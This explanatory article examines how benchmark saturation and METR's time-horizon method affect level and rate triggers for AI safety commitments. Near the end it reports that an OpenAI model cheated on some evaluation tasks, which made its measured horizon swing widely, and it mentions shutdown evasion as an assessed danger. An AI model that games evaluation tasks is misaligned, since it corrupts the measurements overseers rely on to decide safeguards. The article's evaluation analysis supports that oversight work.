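# Open-ended capability measures as triggers for changes in AI safety strategy

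## Why do benchmarks with a top score make weak triggers?

Some AI developers and policy researchers plan to change how they build, guard or release AI systems once a measurement shows that the systems have reached a certain level of ability or are improving at a certain speed. The most familiar measurement is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them and a score from 0 to 100%. Models now go from the bottom of a new benchmark to the top in about a year, sometimes less, and then the score stops moving. Interest has therefore shifted to measures with no top score, such as the length of task a model can complete.

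### Triggers

A trigger is a specified measurement result meant to set off a specified change of plan. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form, in which a company or regulator names in advance a "tripwire capability" that will call for additional protections when it arrives.

A level trigger goes off when a measure reaches a given value. For example, a company might decide to move its models to more secure servers once one of them solves half the problems in a chosen test. Anthropic had a level trigger until February 2026, when, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped a pledge to stop training any AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

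A rate trigger goes off when a measure rises faster than a given rate. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one concerning AI progress at double the baseline rate, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year.

A good trigger needs four things. It must give early warning, because better security or a new monitoring system takes months to build. Anthropic says that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with milder consequences, might be a sensible addition to its policy. The result must also be clear enough that people who would prefer opposite answers still agree on whether the threshold was crossed. The measured quantity must be linked to the danger. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from the danger and proposes six possible future capabilities that could deserve preparation and commitments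 in advance. Finally, readings from different years must be comparable. A rate trigger cannot work without this, because it measures the change between two readings on the same scale.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 2 hours 42 minutes. Using aggressive assumptions about OpenAI's progress, it projected that this task length would reach 13 hours 25 minutes in six months. METR judged that level too low for either of the two dangers it was assessing: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown without human help. A benchmark on which the model already scored near 100% could not support this kind of projection, because the score would have almost no room to rise.

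### Two benchmarks that filled up

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The original set, released in July 2025, had 50 problems, of which Epoch kept 48 private for scoring (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The best score at launch was about 5 or 6%. The Manifold forecasting market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* lists 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later record of 38%.

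Epoch then revised the test, correcting 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removing 7 on 12 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems, 41 of them private. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new flagship model, which on 41 problems means 40 solved, or 97.6%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an aggregator that draws on Epoch's data file, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch began on 29 September.

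Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best model at the release in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.50%, and that the other three on the leaderboard had between 0.10 and 0.40%. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness. A harness is the software through which a model receives the task and acts on it, and the Standard one is the same for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter,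 which lets a model use the memory features its own developer designed.

A fixed-ceiling benchmark has a maximum score. It is saturated when the best models score so close to that maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. A smaller ratio means a more saturated benchmark. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Private benchmarks were not visibly less saturated than public ones, but this finding is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

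### The logistic curve

Why a test goes blind at the top, and also at the bottom, follows from the shape of the relation between ability and score. Suppose that a model has an ability $\theta$ and a problem has a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. When ability is far below difficulty, the chance of success is near zero; it rises steeply as ability passes difficulty, then levels off toward one. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models:

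$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $a$ sets how steep the rise is. At $\theta = b$ the chance is exactly 50%.

Statisticians define the information one answer provides about a model's ability $\theta$ as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. The slope, $a\,p(1-p)$, is the rate at which the expected score changes with ability. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, $p(1-p)$, measures the noise. The information is therefore $a^2 p(1-p)$. With $a = 1$, it is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and 0.0196 at 98%, so a test on which a model scores 98% would need about 13 times as many problems to measure the model's ability as precisely as a test on which it scores 50%.

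The table follows a model whose ability rises past a set of equally difficult problems, with $a = 1$.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Information per problem | Points gained from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1.1 |

On a 41-problem test, a one-unit gain in ability raises the score by nine or ten problems in the middle of the curve and by about half a problem at the top.

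Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. This widens their dynamic range (the span from the weakest to the strongest model that a measure can tell apart), but by less than the number of problems suggests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests, including WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For a model of median ability, the great majority of WMDP-Bio's questions carried very little information, and most of it came from a small number of questions that sharply separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that with ordinary estimates of question difficulty, the information collapses for a large fraction of questions, and that the collapse is worst for the strongest and weakest models.

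Selecting questions better helps up to a point. Hofmann and colleagues match each new question to the model's estimated ability, as adaptive school tests do, and get more precise results from far fewer questions. But the method can only choose from an existing pool, so once a model is well beyond the hardest questions in it, no selection can measure the model's ability precisely.

### What a score near the top can establish

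A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured value, computed so that if researchers repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. A wide interval means the data are compatible with very different true values.

For a model that solves 20 of 41 problems, an exact calculation puts the true success rate between about 33% and 65%. For one that solves 40 of 41, the interval is narrower, from 87% to 99.9%. But converting both intervals to ability through the logistic curve (again with equally difficult problems and $a = 1$) makes the second one wider. It spans about 5.5 units, compared with about 1.3 for the first, which is as large as the gap between a model that solves 6% of such problems and one that solves 94%. A perfect 41 of 41, the result of GPT-6.1 Sol, gives a lower bound on ability but no upper bound.

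A saturated score supports the claim that ability is at least this high, but it doesn't show how much higher the ability is or how fast it is rising. Epoch's next test gives some sense of how much a saturated score can leave unmeasured. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AIs to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, scored 3%. Neither of its scores was near 50%, where a score measures ability precisely.

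ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule also hides differences, because it gives no further credit once an AI is 1.15 times as efficient as the human baseline. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline, making it roughly twice as efficient, and most of that advantage cannot appear in the score. ARC Prize also ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort. The scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but all six fell between 96.7 and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These scores don't show whether the better memory makes the settings equal or the test is too easy to detect the remaining differences.

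How much a ceiling weakens a level trigger depends on where the line is. A test measures most precisely around 50%, so a fixed-ceiling benchmark can work once with a line there, if it really captures the dangerous ability. Akhtar and colleagues similarly note that saturation of a valid test can be useful evidence that models have mastered the task. But the trigger may come with little warning. At 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, each problem gives as little information as it does near the top, so nobody could have told from the launch scores how far away the middle of the scale was. A company that reviewed the results twice a year could have seen "below 1%" at one meeting and 62.7% at the next. With a line at, say, 85%, the outcome would also have depended on the harness, since the same model scored below the line on one and above it on the other.

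A trigger near the top of the scale is worse, because the true ceiling is often lower than 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models' scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90%. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a trigger at 95% would never go off. The original Tier 4 may have had the same defect, since Epoch eventually corrected or removed 19 of its 50 problems. These repairs are necessary, but they change the scale. The rise from about 5% to 97.6% compares scores on two different sets of problems, so its exact size has no clear meaning, though it was clearly large.

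Triggers based on how fast a score rises work worst. Suppose ability grows by one unit every quarter. The score then gains about 3 points a quarter near the bottom of the curve, 23 in the middle and 1 near the top. A trigger set at "more than 20 points in a quarter" would be met only near the middle, even though ability grew at a constant rate. A new test also can't simply continue the old one's trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that each benchmark measures something different, so their curves do not join into one long-term trend.

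### Measures without a top score

Open-ended measures are an attempt to escape this. An open-ended measure is one whose scale has no maximum by definition. The main candidates are these:

- METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time.
- Elo-style ratings are numbers computed from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons.
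- Combined indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, merge many benchmarks into one score.
- Training loss is the average error of a model's predictions in training; it falls as models improve and cannot go below zero, so it belongs to this group only loosely.
- Speed-up factors state how many times faster people work, or research advances, with AI than without it.

A measure whose scale has no maximum can still have a limit in practice, because the tasks, opponents or records behind it are always finite. A time horizon of 1,000 hours is meaningful, for example, but tasks of up to 30 hours can't measure it. Lee describes a model approaching this limit: METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In the same position, a benchmark with a top score would have shown a steady score just under its maximum. The time horizon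 estimate can instead keep rising while its confidence interval widens upward, and a trigger at 40 hours would have fallen inside that interval.

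## How does METR's time horizon work?

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours using a method it first published in March 2025, which measures a model's ability in hours of human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks of very different lengths, ran each model on each task several times, and fitted a curve to the results.

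### Tasks, people and runs

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. Software scores every task.

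A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to measure how long the tasks take. Contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience did the longer tasks, and received bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's staff did the tasks that take under a minute. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four). People's times differ by multiples, and an ordinary average would give the slowest person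 too much weight. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Seven machine-learning research tasks work differently. People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each, so all seven count as 8-hour tasks. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run commands and write code. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR now runs six attempts per task and checks whether the model got its score by a trick. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so anyone using these measurements as a trigger has to allow for that delay.

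Human time is an unusual measure of difficulty. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objects that, for people who know how to do both, solving a certain kind of differential equation may take no longer than multiplying two two-digit numbers, although the equation seems harder. Rein, who co-wrote the paper, answers that the method leaves out expertise on purpose. He says models could already solve Olympiad mathematics problems while failing at errands, so ranking tasks by how few people can do them missed something. He thinks task length may be closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, though he calls this an open question.

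### The formula

The curve is the logistic curve used for benchmark questions, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of its ability and the logarithm of the task's human time in place of the question's difficulty:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

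The fitting program looks for the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. As METR (2026) writes it out, that means maximising

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big[S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t)\log(1 - p_t)\big]$$

where $S_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeeded. The weight $w_t$ is one divided by the square root of the number of similar tasks in the suite, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

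Kwa and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each task from how long it takes humans. Item response theory, the statistical approach behind adaptive school tests, would estimate it from the models' own results. Using human times gives an answer in hours rather than an abstract ability score, and it lets the researchers fit each model separately, so a new model can't change an old model's score. This is a real advantage for a trigger. However, human time only partly predicts what models find difficult, accounting for about 80% of the variation in their average success from task to task.

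Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the predicted success rate is any chosen value $q$:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the expression in brackets is 1/4.

A model might have a 50% horizon of two hours, with each doubling of task length lowering its log-odds of success by 0.6 (with natural logarithms, $\beta$ is about 0.87). A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than two hours, so the model's chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or 77%. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 23%. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of $\log 4$, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes.

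| Task length | Doublings from 2 hours | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −6.9 | 98% |
| 24 minutes | −2.3 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | −1 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 32 hours | 4 | 8% |

### Reading a horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone, as METR (2026) clarified in January. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the work, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

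A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore describes success across a mix of tasks, and a company worried about one particular task can learn little from it.

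Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar because the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success does not address. He argues that plenty of room for improvement remains on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success. He is right about the length of the horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. But the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. A trigger set at a particular horizon length therefore has to specify the success rate, because models will reach that length much later at 80% than at 50%. The choice has mattered less so far for a trigger based on how fast the horizon grows.

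Time horizons at higher reliability are hard to measure. In the example above, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. Measuring it would require many very short tasks with almost no errors in them, since a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the others, but has not measured it.

The formula fits easy and hard tasks with a single slope, so when a model occasionally fails very easy tasks, those failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve crosses 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, because a steeper curve also stays above 80% for longer. Near the top of the task suite, a model's 50% horizon therefore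 depends partly on how it does on very short tasks.

### One scale from 2019 to 2026

A time horizon is a length of time, so it has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI would have an infinite 50% horizon if it could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%. Such an AI would still be limited to what experts can do given enough time.

The main set of longer tasks starts at about a minute, and GPT-3 solved none of them. METR wrote 66 new tasks of between one and 30 seconds to tell the early models apart. GPT-2, from 2019, could not work in the harness at all, so METR gave it zero on everything longer and got a horizon of 2 seconds. Using task length makes it possible to plot GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on one chart, even though they have no useful benchmark in common.

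*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task, and says the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real. It also notes exceptions, such as simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but hard for AI.

The table combines results from the original suite, TH1, and the larger January 2026 suite, TH1.1. METR did not rerun the oldest models on TH1.1, so it kept their TH1 values to keep the series complete.

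| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | TH1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | TH1.1 |
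| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | TH1.1, corrected |

The horizon grew by a factor of more than 20,000 from the first row of the table to the last, or about 14 doublings in seven years. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November.

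The word "corrected" in the last row refers to a mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026. The fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model's 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so strong models' horizons came out too long. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too short for the opposite reason. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring Claude Opus 4.5 down from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes, so the table probably understates the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

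### Doubling times

To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of the leading models. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The original fit by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR gave three doubling times, each for a line with a different start date. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures. The final column shows when the trend would reach 167 hours, a month of human work, starting from Opus 4.5's uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025.

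| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Trend reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

All three doubling times come from the same chart, but the dates they imply are up to a year and a half apart. A trigger defined only as "the time horizon doubles faster than every four months" would have been met in January 2026 on the trend since 2024, but not on the trend since 2023. The trends over shorter periods are also based on fewer models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and none for the 89-day figure. All three figures predate the March correction, which should lengthen them somewhat because the mistake had overstated the time horizons of strong models and understated those of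 weak ones. Changes to the task suite also affected the estimates. On TH1, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days.

Within one suite, the trend is still more trustworthy than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in difficulty for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will lengthen every model's horizon, shifting the trend line upward without making it much steeper. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

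Kwa and colleagues show that a forecast is more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to a proportional error in the current time horizon. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling later, or about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later. For a trigger set at a particular time horizon, measuring the horizon wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, which is about seven months on the slowest trend line and three on the fastest.

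A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AIs and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks taking 2 minutes. Models could therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress would seem to speed up as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, even if their underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

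### Forecasts

Because the unit stays useful for years, people can make forecasts with a number and a date that others can check. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The revised version moved the early end to mid-2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes up a sizable share of computing spending.

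Some forecasters also use the time horizon to help predict larger developments in AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters, Daniel, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The reasons for the change included newly measured models and the switch to TH1.1, so part of it came from new information about AI and part from a revised way of measuring the horizon.

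In a rough poll, 12 METR staff members gave an average 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, if METR was still reporting a comparable measure. Ten respondents gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours by then.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

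Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally because its confidence interval was very wide, and she put more weight on the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

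The trend lines support her. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the time horizon would reach 24 hours in mid-June if it doubled every 131 days, and in late August even if it doubled every 196.5 days. If a company had planned to introduce new safeguards at 24 hours and used her January median to schedule them, it would have had four to six months less than it expected.

Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, which requires the time horizon to double about every 108 days from Opus 4.6's estimate. She cautioned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to check the number, and that the idea of a time horizon might begin to stop being meaningful for work that lasts several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months usually consists of shorter pieces that a team can share. If AI agents learn to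 divide and track such projects well, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

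## Does the time horizon have a ceiling in practice?

The time horizon does have a ceiling in practice, and the leading models reached it in the first half of 2026. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by then its suite had few of those left. METR has since raised the ceiling by building TH2, a suite with longer tasks, but each further increase costs more than the last.

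### Why the upper limit runs away

The logistic fit puts the 50% horizon at the task length where a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 took people 8 hours or more and only five took 16 hours or more. To see how little we can learn from five tasks, suppose they all take 20 hours, the model attempts each once, and each doubling of task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by 0.6, as in the earlier example.

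| True 50% horizon | Expected successes out of 5 | Chance of solving all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| 40 hours | 3.2 | 11% |
| 160 hours | 4.3 | 47% |
| 640 hours | 4.8 | 78% |

Increasing a model's time horizon from 10 hours to 40 adds about one and a half successes on average, while another fourfold increase, from 160 hours to 640, adds only about half a success. The 160-hour model's count typically varies by more than that through chance, so these five tasks can't distinguish a horizon of one working month from a horizon of four. If a model solves all five, its true horizon is very unlikely to be 10 hours, so the result sets a fairly firm lower limit. It sets no upper limit, because five successes become more likely as the assumed horizon gets longer.

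METR's confidence intervals show the same effect. METR computes them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new suite at random from the existing task families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Suppose a model still fails only three long tasks. In a simplified version that draws individual tasks, about one new suite in twenty leaves out all three, and its curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. Only 2.5% of the results lie above the interval's upper limit, so these suites are enough to set it.

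Adding long tasks tightens the upper limit on the time horizon. With the original suite, which had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With the 31 such tasks in TH1.1, it fell to 2.3 times the estimate. When METR announced TH1.1, it conceded that the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) traces the problem to the original tasks, most of which took its contractors 8 hours or less.

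### Readings at the edge of TH1.1

METR released TH1.1 at the end of January 2026, but the narrower intervals lasted only about three weeks. On 20 February it added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval had an upper limit 5.5 times the estimate. The first four rows below predate the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
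| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | at most 3.4 |

David Rein of METR said the Opus 4.6 result was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Lee is right about the horizon estimate alone, but Cotra had other reasons to believe progress was rapid, including the long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved.

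Claude Mythos Preview has a higher reading than Opus 4.6 but a lower upper limit. Upper limits in this region are a poor guide to which model is stronger, because they rest on so few tasks that they can move either way from one model to the next. The lower limits are more useful. They rose from 5 hours for Opus 4.6 to 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview, which would be enough to meet a trigger set at 8 hours.

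METR's measurements page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and METR warns against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity. It publishes a figure once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, and such estimates are harder to get near the top of the suite.

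METR's next estimate was for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026. The model cheated on some of the tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The horizon was 11.3 hours if every cheat counted as a failure, more than 270 hours if every cheat counted as a success, and 71 hours under a third scoring method. Confidence intervals don't capture this uncertainty, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

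The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. The lowest puts GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Opus 4.6, and the highest puts it at more than 20 times Opus 4.6's figure. Scoring matters this much because the model was near the limit of what the task suite can measure. In the middle of the scale, rescoring a few runs barely moves the curve because many other results constrain it. At the top, a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, so changing the score on one of them can move that point a long way.

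Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. To find cheating, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. The time horizon of a model that cheats often will depend partly on how well this search works.

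A task suite can saturate at any time horizon, even a short one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning, which is usually minutes. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the suite, so the estimate is a range from 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The same suite had earlier supported a median forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of Astra's range is above that. A level trigger at 7 minutes would clearly have gone off, but people could dispute whether one at 30 minutes should have.

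### The November 2026 update

METR published its next capability update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues note in its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that TH2 includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

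The reported doubling time across both suites is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. This is between the two faster trends METR gave in January. If the figure is right, the problems at the top of TH1.1's range did not obscure a slowdown.

Calculating a doubling time across two suites assumes that an hour means the same on both. When METR last changed suites, from TH1 to TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed these changes mainly to the different tasks and random noise between runs, and thought its move to new testing software mattered much less. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 55% jump equals about 2.3 months of progress. An error of that size hardly affects a trend over several years, but it could determine whether a rate trigger based on the past six months is met.

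### What longer tasks cost

The largest obstacle to a suite of longer tasks is timing people on them. If METR wanted 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts at every task, it would need 3,600 hours of human work, compared with 2,529 hours for the entire original suite. Failed attempts would add more, because only successful times count toward a task's length. The same plan with tasks that take a working month would need about 15,000 hours, and each attempt would last more than a quarter of a doubling time before METR had tested any model.

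METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long the tasks take instead of timing people on them. In TH1, six of the 14 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured human times. In TH1.1, only five of 31 did. Estimating lets the suite grow quickly, but a mistaken estimate shifts the horizon just as a mistaken measurement would.

The tasks also need repair. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third of the suite. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an error in the scoring program, or a loophole that made cheating easy. A project of several weeks can contain more of these faults than a ten-minute exercise, and a checker has far more to understand.

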